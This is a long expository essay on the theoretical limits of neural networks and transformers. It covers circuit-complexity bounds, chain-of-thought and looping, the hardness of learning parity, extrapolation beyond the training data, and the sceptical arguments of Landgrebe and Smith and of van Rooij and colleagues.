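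A transformer that answers in one pass processes all the swaps at once and can combine them in pairs. The first two swaps in the table together move the cup in position 3 to position 1, and the next two move the cup in position 1 to position 2. Combining those moves takes the ball from position 3 to position 2. Each round of pairing halves the number of moves left, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of rounds, so it can't combine arbitrarily long lists of swaps this way.

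Nobody knows a method for tracking five shuffled cups that always works in a fixed number of rounds with a circuit of manageable size. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as tracking five objects, so such a method would show that TC⁰ = NC¹. Circuits of a fixed depth can, however, track three cups.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, tested this by training small networks to track five objects as they were rearranged. Simple recurrent networks learned the task with one layer, since they can store the current arrangement and update it after every move. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn it. State-space models, a newer design that looks recurrent but allows only restricted updates, also failed. The paper proves that the common versions have the same TC⁰ limit.

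In principle, though, thirty layers that each carried out one round of pairing could handle a billion swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on this task learn to combine moves this way. They took internal values from a run on one sequence, inserted them into a run on another, and checked whether the answer changed. The stretch of text that mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, as it would with pairing. They found no sign that the models processed the moves one at a time. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 arrangements, but these models were sometimes less reliable on long sequences. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it can't explain why a particular model fails on thirty swaps.

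The task is much simpler if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. At each step, it only has to read the latest arrangement and the next swap, then write the new arrangement. There are ten possible swaps and 120 arrangements, so 1,200 rules cover every case. Tracking a thousand swaps requires writing a thousand arrangements, but no extra layers.

### What chain of thought adds

This written working is called a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their limit doesn't apply to a model that can read its own earlier output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they worked out how much the extra text helps. The table shows their results, except for the last row, which comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta. Throughout, n is the length of the input.

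| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more, and at most L |
| About n | Five cups, and any other process with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

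Their proof has the transformer write one token, or fragment of text, for each step of a Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find where the head is now, uses attention to find the last time the head was on that cell, and looks up what the machine wrote there, so it doesn't need to store the tape. The proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count, and a small change to how the layers rescale their numbers.

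Networks can also evaluate a circuit by writing out intermediate steps. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), earlier work showed that two layers are enough to evaluate any circuit of polynomial size, given polynomially many steps. The network writes a longer text instead of using the extra layers that a deep circuit would otherwise require.

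P covers most of what people call practical computation, but a polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. If the input has 1,000 tokens, n³ is a billion steps, and each step requires a full run of the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can hold. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes over a million moves, so even a perfect solver could not write them out in that space.

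The theorems also assume that every step is correct. If each step independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, a chain of a thousand steps would be error-free only about 37% of the time. A model that can check and correct its work may do better.

### Padding and looping

Chain of thought is slow because the network must generate tokens one at a time. Researchers have therefore studied ways to add computation while keeping more of the parallelism. Padding appends blank tokens to the input, which gives the network more places to store intermediate results. Looping runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights.

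Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. Adding about log n loops extends this to TC¹, the corresponding class for circuits of logarithmic depth, which includes following five cups. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that when precision is limited to a constant number of bits per value, looped and padded transformers can do only what circuits of the same depth can do without threshold gates.

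If the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of log n, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are not in NC, because their steps have to happen one after another. If they are right, no parallel method, including looping, can solve those problems quickly.

### Which version of the objection survives

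"Not universal enough" is therefore a reasonable description of a fixed transformer that has to answer at once. Some of its limits are proved, and the more interesting ones follow from conjectures that most experts accept. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that the parallel processing that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale also limits them, and that any equally parallel design will probably have similar limits. They saw this as a possible weakness of scaling up language models, but said the restriction might also help learning.

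The objection is much weaker against a network that can take more steps. Bui's phrase "static function approximators" fits a single pass, but the same weights in a loop, with space to write intermediate results, can run any algorithm that fits in the available time and memory. With chain of thought, the loop only copies the network's output back into its input, and the network determines everything that is written, so a sceptic has little reason to credit the loop instead of the network.

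A language model with access to tools can write a short program to follow the cups and get the answer for a million swaps in seconds, but an ordinary computer does the tracking. As with proof checkers, this counts against the sceptical claim only if the claim is about systems built around a network, rather than networks alone, and only if the network can work out which program to write.

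## Can training find the network that the theorems promise?

The theorems so far show that suitable weights exist for a very wide range of tasks, but not how to find them. Training has to find them from examples. The search for weights that fit the examples may take too long, or it may end with weights that fit the examples but give wrong answers on other inputs.

### A network with three units

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the right weights can be hard even for a tiny network. Their network had any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden or output unit was a threshold unit, which returns 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is above zero and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given list of examples is NP-complete. A method that always decided this quickly would give a quick method for every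 problem in NP, and most researchers believe that none exists.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem into a training problem. Suppose a host has to seat people at two tables so that no committee has all its members at the same table. The network has one input per person and must output 1 when nobody is present, 0 when any one person is present alone, and 1 when exactly the members of one committee are present. Suppose also that the output unit returns 1 only when both hidden units do.

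Each person alone must then switch off at least one hidden unit. Everyone who switches off the first unit sits at table 1, and everyone else sits at table 2. If a whole committee sat at table 1, its members' negative weights would add up and switch off the first unit for the committee too, but a committee's required output is 1. So any weights that fit the examples give a valid seating plan, and any valid plan gives weights that fit the examples. Blum and Rivest extended the proof to other kinds of output unit.

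This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training data don't encode seating problems. It also depends on the network having only two hidden units. With one ReLU unit per example, fitting is easy. We can project the examples onto a line where no two of them coincide, then join the points with the hinge construction, which takes only simple arithmetic. A larger network can therefore make the search much easier, but a network that fits every example may still be wrong between them.

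### No free lunch

Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and the answer is yes or no. The training data cover six of the eight possible inputs. The other two can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the training data. If all four are equally likely, any prediction about the unseen inputs is right half the time on average.

Under David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996), every learning method has the same accuracy on inputs outside the training data when averaged over all possible target functions, with equal weight on each. A method that beats chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others.

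The equal weighting is a very strong assumption. With 30-bit inputs, a target function is a table of about a billion yes-or-no entries. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in a million of these tables can be described with even 20 bits less than the table itself takes up. The average is therefore almost entirely over tables with no pattern. Nobody wants to learn those, and a human brain couldn't learn them either, so the theorem is no reason to think brains can do something networks can't.

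It does show that a learner needs some inductive bias. Ting (2026) says in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* that learning from finite data is impossible without such a bias.

### Thirty bits

Gradient descent can also fail when the pattern is simple and data is plentiful. The standard example is parity, where each bit string's label depends on whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of positions is odd or even. A 30-bit string has 2³⁰ possible subsets of positions, or about a billion.

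Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with one hidden layer on this task in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They used 10 ReLU units per input bit, although 1.5 per bit are enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

The reason is that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the secret one. With squared error, the gradient for each weight is an average, over all inputs, of the network's error multiplied by the effect of that weight on the output. The target affects this average only through its correlation with the weight's effect. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of a function's correlations with all the parities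 therefore add up to no more than the function's own average square, so a weight's effect can't correlate strongly with a billion parities at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for d input bits, the part of the gradient that varies with the target has an average square of at most G²/2^d, where G² is a limit on the average squared effect of the weights on the output. Its typical size is therefore at most G/2^(d/2).

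| Input bits | Possible parities | Typical size of the informative part, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3% of G |
| 20 | about a million | 0.1% of G |
| 30 | about a billion | 0.003% of G |

The bound holds for any architecture and any given setting of the weights, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks. Developers estimate the gradient from a sample of m examples, which adds a random error of very roughly G/√m. For 30 bits, this error shrinks to the size of the signal only at about a billion examples. That is also the number of possible inputs, so a lookup table would do as well.

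Yet a different algorithm, Gaussian elimination, solves the problem easily. Suppose there are three bits and the examples are 110 (odd), 011 (odd) and 111 (even). The first and third examples differ only in the third bit, and one is odd while the other is even, so position 3 is in the subset. The second example then implies that position 2 is not, and the first implies that position 1 is. With 30 positions, the same method almost always finds the secret subset from 40 random examples.

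A small network can therefore represent parity, and another algorithm can learn it, but ordinary gradient-based training can't find it. It is less clear how much this matters for intelligence. Few people would spot the rule by looking at strings of 30 bits either, and those who know the algebra would use it. The difficulty also comes from not knowing which positions count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the task if every position counts.

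### Showing the working

Training can succeed on such tasks if the examples include intermediate answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small images that each contained one straight line, sloping up or down. The network received several images and had to determine whether the number of lines sloping down was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also trained part of the network to identify each line's direction, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps.

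The problem was again that the gradient carried too little information. The researchers measured the useful signal and found that it fell far below the noise at three images. They also ruled out the usual explanation, a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error.

A running tally helps with the parity of bits in the same way. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, and the input is 10111.

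| Position | Bit | Running answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd |
| 3 | 1 | even |
| 4 | 1 | odd |
| 5 | 1 | odd |

If the training examples include the running answers, the learner has to choose between only two possibilities at each position, instead of among a billion subsets at once. For example, if a 1 at position 3 flips the running answer, that position is in the subset, and if a 1 at position 5 leaves it unchanged, that position isn't. This is chain of thought used as training material, so written working can make a task easier to learn as well as easier to compute. But somebody has to supply the intermediate answers, and for language models some of them come from textbooks and worked solutions.

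### What gradient descent can learn in principle

What gradient descent can learn depends on details of the procedure, particularly how many examples go into each step. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, so the parity result doesn't show that gradient descent is a fundamentally weak way to learn.

In its basic form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network's weights after each example. Abbe and Sandon showed that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions, such as parities, in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, this form of SGD can train a network of polynomial size to learn it almost as accurately. Their result requires specially chosen starting weights rather than random ones, so that the network emulates the other algorithm as SGD updates it. The same starting weights can work for every problem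 that is learnable within given limits on time and examples.

Full gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step. Abbe and Sandon proved that if this average contains even a tiny amount of random noise, no starting point lets the method learn parities. For large enough n, it fails on strings of n bits even when the noise has variance 2^(−n/10) and training runs for almost 2^(n/10) steps. The examples' contributions mostly cancel out in the average, as in the calculation above. But a single example gives a complete equation about the secret subset, which the emulated algorithm can use.

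Full gradient descent can still learn parities of just a few bits. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 positions out of 30, but 155 million ways to choose 15. The informative part of the gradient shrinks as the number of possible choices grows, so the method can learn parities of k bits efficiently only if k stays fixed as the strings get longer.

What gradient descent can learn depends on the precision of its gradients as well as on averaging. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), SGD can emulate any learner that works from examples if its gradients are precise enough for the number of examples in each step. Full gradient descent can do the same if its gradients are calculated to enough digits. If the gradients are too coarse, SGD can learn only what methods limited to approximate averages over the data can learn.

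Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run another algorithm inside a network in this way. Their positive result is better evidence against a proof of impossibility than evidence of what actual systems can learn, because real training usually starts from random weights. But any claim that gradient descent can't learn something has to account for the starting weights, the precision and the number of examples per step.

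### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some classes of problems, accurate and stable neural networks exist, but no training algorithm can compute them, no matter how much time and data it has. They studied problems such as reconstructing a medical image from incomplete measurements. A network for this task is stable if a small error in the measurements causes only a small error in the image.

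Whether training can find the network depends on how much accuracy is required. For some classes of problems, no algorithm can reliably compute a network that is correct to three digits. For the same classes, two digits are possible, but there may be no limit on how much data is needed. A small sample is enough for one digit.

A simplified example shows how an answer can exist and still be uncomputable. An algorithm must name the cheaper of two routes, or either one if they cost the same. It can read any finite number of digits of each cost. Suppose both costs begin 1.000000. However many zeros the algorithm reads, it must eventually stop and name a route, and the unread digits could make the other one cheaper. No algorithm can therefore always find a right answer, even though one always exists. The difference in cost would be negligible here, but if the answer were an image, choosing the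 wrong one could matter a lot.

The limit applies to every algorithm, not only gradient descent, so it is no reason to prefer another approach to AI. Colbrook and his co-authors also found conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks, and gave a method for computing them.

### A claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim. It says that creating human-like or human-level cognition is formally proved to be intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast to be feasible, and that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The argument is about learning from data and has six steps.

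1. Human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle.
2. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can sample pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person does in it. If her task is intractable, so is the real one.
3. She needs only a modest success. Her method must find a program of limited length that behaves suitably somewhat more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, chance is 1%.
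4. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable. The input is a source of random examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to tell which.
5. A learning method as good as Dr Ingenia's would solve that problem. Run it on the source, test the program it produces on new examples, and see whether it beats chance.
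6. Therefore no efficient method of this kind exists.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy rejects the fifth step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that one symbol stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. That could include the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be unpredictable. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on scrambled data.

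If the proof were sound, the same steps would show that nobody can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, but researchers did so in 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. According to Guerzhoy, the proof does establish that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which has been well known since the 1980s. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in general.

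Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than real engineering in some ways, but requiring her method to cope with every possible source of data may make it far harder in others. So the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

One possible repair is to argue that human behaviour might include functions that no method can learn, because people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble data. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, as it did for parity. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, prediction is impossible, but failing to guess a secret key doesn't show a lack of intelligence. A successful repair would also have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and rule out every inductive bias that might suit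 it.

I find no published answer to these points in the later literature at hand.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, restates the original conclusion and adds that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. Guerzhoy is right on the formal point, because a proof about arbitrary data establishes nothing definite about human data. He acknowledges that he has not proved that human-like behaviour is learnable.

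Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply. Surprisingly many are about learnability. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could presumably represent one, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether a network can learn it from text.

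He also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, their appearance on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a fair reply to the broadest claims of intractability, but it is weaker against claims about machine learning, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and did not work by imitating recorded behaviour.

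### Why training usually works

Real data are far from the worst case. Guerzhoy's examples include natural images, which have a hierarchical structure, and human chess moves, which obey the rules of chess. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how much this matters by training standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. With the true labels, the same designs classified most new photographs correctly. Their capacity to memorise was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the data.

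The architecture can make the search easier too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to find the bends in a line graph from its heights at 100 evenly spaced points. The change of slope at any point is the previous height, minus twice the current height, plus the next height. A layer that connects every input to every output has 10,000 weights and must learn this rule separately at each point. A convolutional layer applies the same three weights everywhere. Both can represent the solution exactly, but with n points, the first needs on the order of n^3.5 training steps or more, and the second about n^3. Rescaling the inputs to the convolutional layer reduced the number of steps and made it independent of n. A deeper network without convolution or rescaling still missed the fine details.

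Size also helps. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data. The two-unit network in the first section could get stuck because both its units returned zero. With thousands of units and random starting weights, some will almost certainly return nonzero values for the examples. Since 2018, theorists have proved that gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly if the network is wide enough. Zhao cautions that such proofs cover training in which the network's internal features barely change, so they may not explain how networks learn useful features.

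None of this explains why a network that could memorise its data generalises instead. Part of the answer seems to be a bias towards simple functions. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied this bias in 2025 with networks that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all without any pattern. But networks with random weights compute simple functions vastly more often than they would if every function were equally likely. The researchers could weaken this bias by changing how they chose the starting weights. They combined the bias with how well each function fitted the data, and accurately predicted which functions SGD would find. They concluded that the bias offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, and that it helps networks generalise because real data have structure too.

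Seven bits is far less than a language model handles, but there is also evidence from larger networks. The transformers that learned to track shuffled objects in 2025 did so by combining moves in pairs, a method nobody had programmed in. Guerzhoy also cites work from 2019 in which SGD learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

A function that is easy to describe may not be simple for a network. Parity takes one sentence to define, but flipping any relevant bit reverses the answer, and networks tend to prefer functions that change less abruptly. In Marcus's number-copying experiment, the rule "the last digit is always 0" was simple for the network but wrong. Nobody can yet calculate in advance how well these preferences will suit a complicated task, such as writing a proof or running a business. Ting compares the theory of deep learning to thermodynamics, which was developed after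 steam engines had been working for decades.

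## Do learned functions hold outside the data and in a changing world?

Marcus's networks failed on odd numbers after training on even ones, and the two-unit network in the first section was exact between 0 and 2 but wrong at 3. In both cases, the inputs were unlike the training examples. Some sceptics think the debate should focus on such inputs, because the world keeps producing them.

### Approximation without a boundary

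The approximation theorems need a bounded domain because a ReLU network with finitely many units has finitely many bends. With a single input, its graph is therefore a straight line beyond the last bend. Suppose the target is sin x on the whole number line. A sloping line eventually leaves the range between −1 and 1 and keeps moving further away. A flat line is off by at least 1 somewhere, because the sine keeps returning to both 1 and −1. So no ReLU network of any size has a worst-case error below 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0.

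Van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, worked out which functions neural networks can approximate uniformly over an unbounded input space. One hidden layer is enough for any continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin. Networks cannot approximate sin x or eˣ uniformly over this space unless the activation function is specially designed for them. For sigmoidal activations and two or more inputs, a second hidden layer extends the range of functions that networks can approximate, but further layers do not.

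A smoothed version of AND, which equals 1 when both inputs are at least 1 and 0 when either is negative, needs that second layer. For two opposite points far from the origin, each unit in a one-layer network is fully on at one point and fully off at the other, so the network's outputs at the two points add up to the same total for nearly every such pair. The smoothed AND's outputs add up to 1 if the two inputs at each point have the same sign, and to 0 if they have opposite signs. Every one-layer network is therefore off by at least 1/4 at some point.

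These limits matter less for real machines, whose inputs are bounded, as a pixel's brightness is. In practice, learned functions start to become unreliable well within those bounds, at the edge of the training data.

### A sine wave past the edge

Twelve straight pieces, each π/6 wide, can join points on the graph of sin x from −π to π. The hinge construction turns these pieces into a ReLU network that stays within 0.035 of sin x on that interval. The last piece has a slope of −3/π, and the network has no bend after it, so it continues along the same line beyond π.

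| Input x | sin x | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1 |
| π | 0 | 0 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2π | 0 | −3 |
| 3π | 0 | −6 |
| 101π | 0 | −300 |

More units don't help. With a thousand pieces, the last slope would be almost exactly −1 and the output at 3π would be about −6.28, which is slightly worse. More data from the same interval doesn't help either. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a similar example, in which networks of a fixed size fit x² between −3 and 3, and extra training points only move the bends to better places. With a loop that subtracts 2π until the input is no greater than π, the same twelve pieces would work for any positive number, but something has to supply the rule about 2π.

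The weights in this example come from a formula, whereas *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers fitted straight lines to the outputs of ReLU networks along rays from the origin, beyond the training range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Having a finite number of bends guarantees that a network's output eventually becomes straight along each ray, but these outputs did so almost at once. For extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that the slope at a distance t from the origin is within roughly 1/t of its final value. Accordingly, trained networks failed to continue quadratics, cosines and square roots.

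The networks did continue linear functions correctly, as long as the training data covered every direction from the origin. If one input never varied, or was always positive, they often failed. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

Their results suggested building the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture and leaving only the linear part to be learned. To find shortest routes, for example, a network has to add road lengths and compare the totals. If designers build in the comparison, the network only has to learn addition. Networks built this way did well on maps larger than those in training and with road lengths that were not in the training data. But designers must understand the task or search through many designs.

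### Work since then

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network with five hidden layers on sin x between −π and π, using tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, instead of ReLU. Its average error was 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% between π and 3π. When they gave the same design sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error outside was also 0.3%. This is unsurprising, because the input sin x was also the target. But both networks did equally well inside the interval, so their performance there couldn't be used to tell which one would fail outside it.

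Learned functions can fail outside the data because many functions agree on any limited stretch of data and diverge beyond it. The first five terms of the sine's Taylor series, up to x⁹, form a polynomial that stays within 0.01 of sin x from −π to π. At 3π, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues proved that if the data are noisy enough compared with the gap between two candidate functions, no test on data from that stretch can reliably tell them apart. This limit applies to every learner, including humans. A few measurements just outside the stretch can distinguish the candidates.

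Earlier training can supply the missing assumption. The researchers also tested TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, without changing its weights. It continued the sine wave with an error of only 8.9%. But when the data came from the polynomial, it still predicted something close to a sine wave, and its error was 99.8%. The model evidently had an inductive bias towards repeating patterns, which usually helps because waves are far more common in nature than ninth-degree polynomials.

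In May 2026, Aguilar and colleagues called guaranteed extrapolation in deep learning an unsolved problem. In September, *Into the danger zone* (2026) gave guarantees for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. The guarantees extend well past the training range, but they require a rough idea of where the new inputs will lie, and unbounded ranges are still much harder. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, divides the training data into concentric shells and treats them as a sequence to continue outwards. The method matched or beat others on a cosine and on air-quality readings. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) suggests combining networks with symbolic models, much as Marcus does.

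But networks need not fail outside the data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are many inputs, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. With 1,000 training examples, each with 784 inputs that vary independently, the chance that a new example's first input falls within the range already seen is 999/1001, but the chance that all 784 do is only about 21%. The convex hull lies within those ranges, so the chance of falling inside it is even lower. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, but the same effect means ordinary generalisation already involves a kind of extrapolation. Success depends on whether the network's biases suit the ways new inputs differ from old ones.

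### What a good test score guarantees

Statistical learning theory describes the gap between past and future performance with two quantities. The loss measures how bad one answer is, for example 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical risk of a network f is its average loss on the n examples that developers have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

The true risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on new cases drawn from a probability distribution D. The standard guarantees assume that the training examples, test examples and cases met in use are all independent draws from D.

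Under that assumption, a test is very informative. If a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, its true error rate is probably between 4.6% and 5.4%, however it works. If a tenth of the cases in use are instead of a new kind, and the classifier gets all of those wrong, the error rate rises to about 14.5%. A small distribution shift can therefore raise the error rate only by a limited amount, but if every case is of a new kind, the test result places no limit on the error rate.

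### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the shared distribution never exists for intelligence. They start by claiming that a human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system. Such a system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They add that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories.

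They illustrate the difference with a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The factors average 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, a typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, but a few extremely lucky players raise the expected wealth to about $13,150.

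They infer from non-ergodicity that the data a network meets in use will always be distributed differently from its training data, so excellent test results guarantee nothing about future performance. They accept that networks have enough representational capacity, but object that the approximation theorems assume a fixed function on a bounded domain. In a changing world there may be no stable function to approximate. Computers can only run models, and in their view nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system. They conclude that machines will never have general intelligence.

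The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a single sentence describes it completely, which casts doubt on one step in this argument. A learner that predicted players' wealth directly would keep meeting amounts it had never seen, but one that looked at the ratio of each round's wealth to the last would only ever see 1.5 and 0.6, equally often. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then non-ergodicity alone does not make those systems impossible to learn. The argument requires the much stronger claim that these systems, however one represents them, contain too few recurring patterns to support intelligent behaviour. Language clearly contains some recurring patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models of it.

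### Could a computer simulate a brain?

One reply to any claim of impossibility is that the brain is a physical object. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then some computer could in theory do whatever a brain does.

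Landgrebe and Smith answer first that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Second, they argue that a simulation needs the right equations and starting state. For a brain, that would mean measuring roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, which nobody can do. Finally, they say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment.

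The second answer is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a particular brain atom by atom. It is a weaker argument against machine learning, which doesn't start from a brain scan. The third sets a standard that people don't meet either, since no human brain predicts an open environment. If a perfect simulation of a competent engineer were connected to suitable senses and limbs, it would presumably be competent too.

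When the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed Landgrebe and Smith's book, one reader objected that their argument proves too much, because anything mathematically impossible for a computer is also impossible for a human. Another reader observed that a materialist need not believe that the laws of physics are computable. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but they don't rely on this argument. They explicitly claim that the brain's dynamics are unobtainable, not that they are uncomputable. So they disagree with their opponents about what people can find out or train, and general principles of physics can't settle that.

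### Success without a shared distribution

The standard guarantees assume that training and new data share a distribution, but networks can succeed without this, as some did when they found shortest routes on maps larger than those in their training data. Prediction with expert advice even offers guarantees without that assumption. In each round, a learner chooses among the recommendations of many forecasting rules, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, its expected error rate is at most about two percentage points above that of the best single rule, even if an opponent fixed the whole sequence of outcomes in advance. This guarantee is only relative to the best rule, so it doesn't ensure a low error rate when all the rules are bad.

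Whether the target is stable also depends on what counts as the input. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over the years, so no fixed function of the question alone can always be right, but one that also takes in today's newspaper can be. More generally, a system can base each action on everything it has observed so far, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed.

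Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 1,000 tosses, and then someone secretly swaps it for one that lands heads 10% of the time. A learner that settled on always predicting heads drops from 90% right to 10%. A fixed rule that predicts whichever side came up more often in the last 21 tosses does badly for about a dozen tosses, then returns to roughly 90% without any signal that the coin was swapped.

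This reply has limits too. The rule would be useless if someone swapped the coin after every toss. A network has to learn how to adapt during training, and what it learns may not suit a new kind of change. TimesFM adapted well to the sine wave and badly to the polynomial. Developers can retrain a system when the world changes, but that takes time. Landgrebe and Smith could add that the way the world changes also changes. But people's ways of adapting also come from the past, through evolution, upbringing and experience.

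### People in the same world

Humans live among the same complex systems and cope with them. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. This doesn't seem to help their argument, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a childhood have prepared the brain. And if brains are material and can do this, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why no trained machine could, beyond the fact that no one can write down a full model of the brain.

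In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that computers can't model complex systems accurately, but he argues that "coping" with such systems can mean two things. One is performing as well as someone who had accurate models, which people don't do. The other is getting by with rules of thumb, such as packing both sunscreen and an umbrella because nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now. A computer may be able to do that too. Simon also distinguishes between copying one brain and building something of the same general kind. Similarly, forecasters can simulate a realistic hurricane even though they can't predict exactly which houses a given hurricane will hit.

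In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, makes a related objection to the 2022 book on which the newer essay builds. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. He says the book's argument requires the stronger claim but supports only the weaker one, partly by citing eminent physicists who doubted that a breakthrough would come. Turing's result about programs that never stop does establish the stronger kind of impossibility, because he derived a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists.

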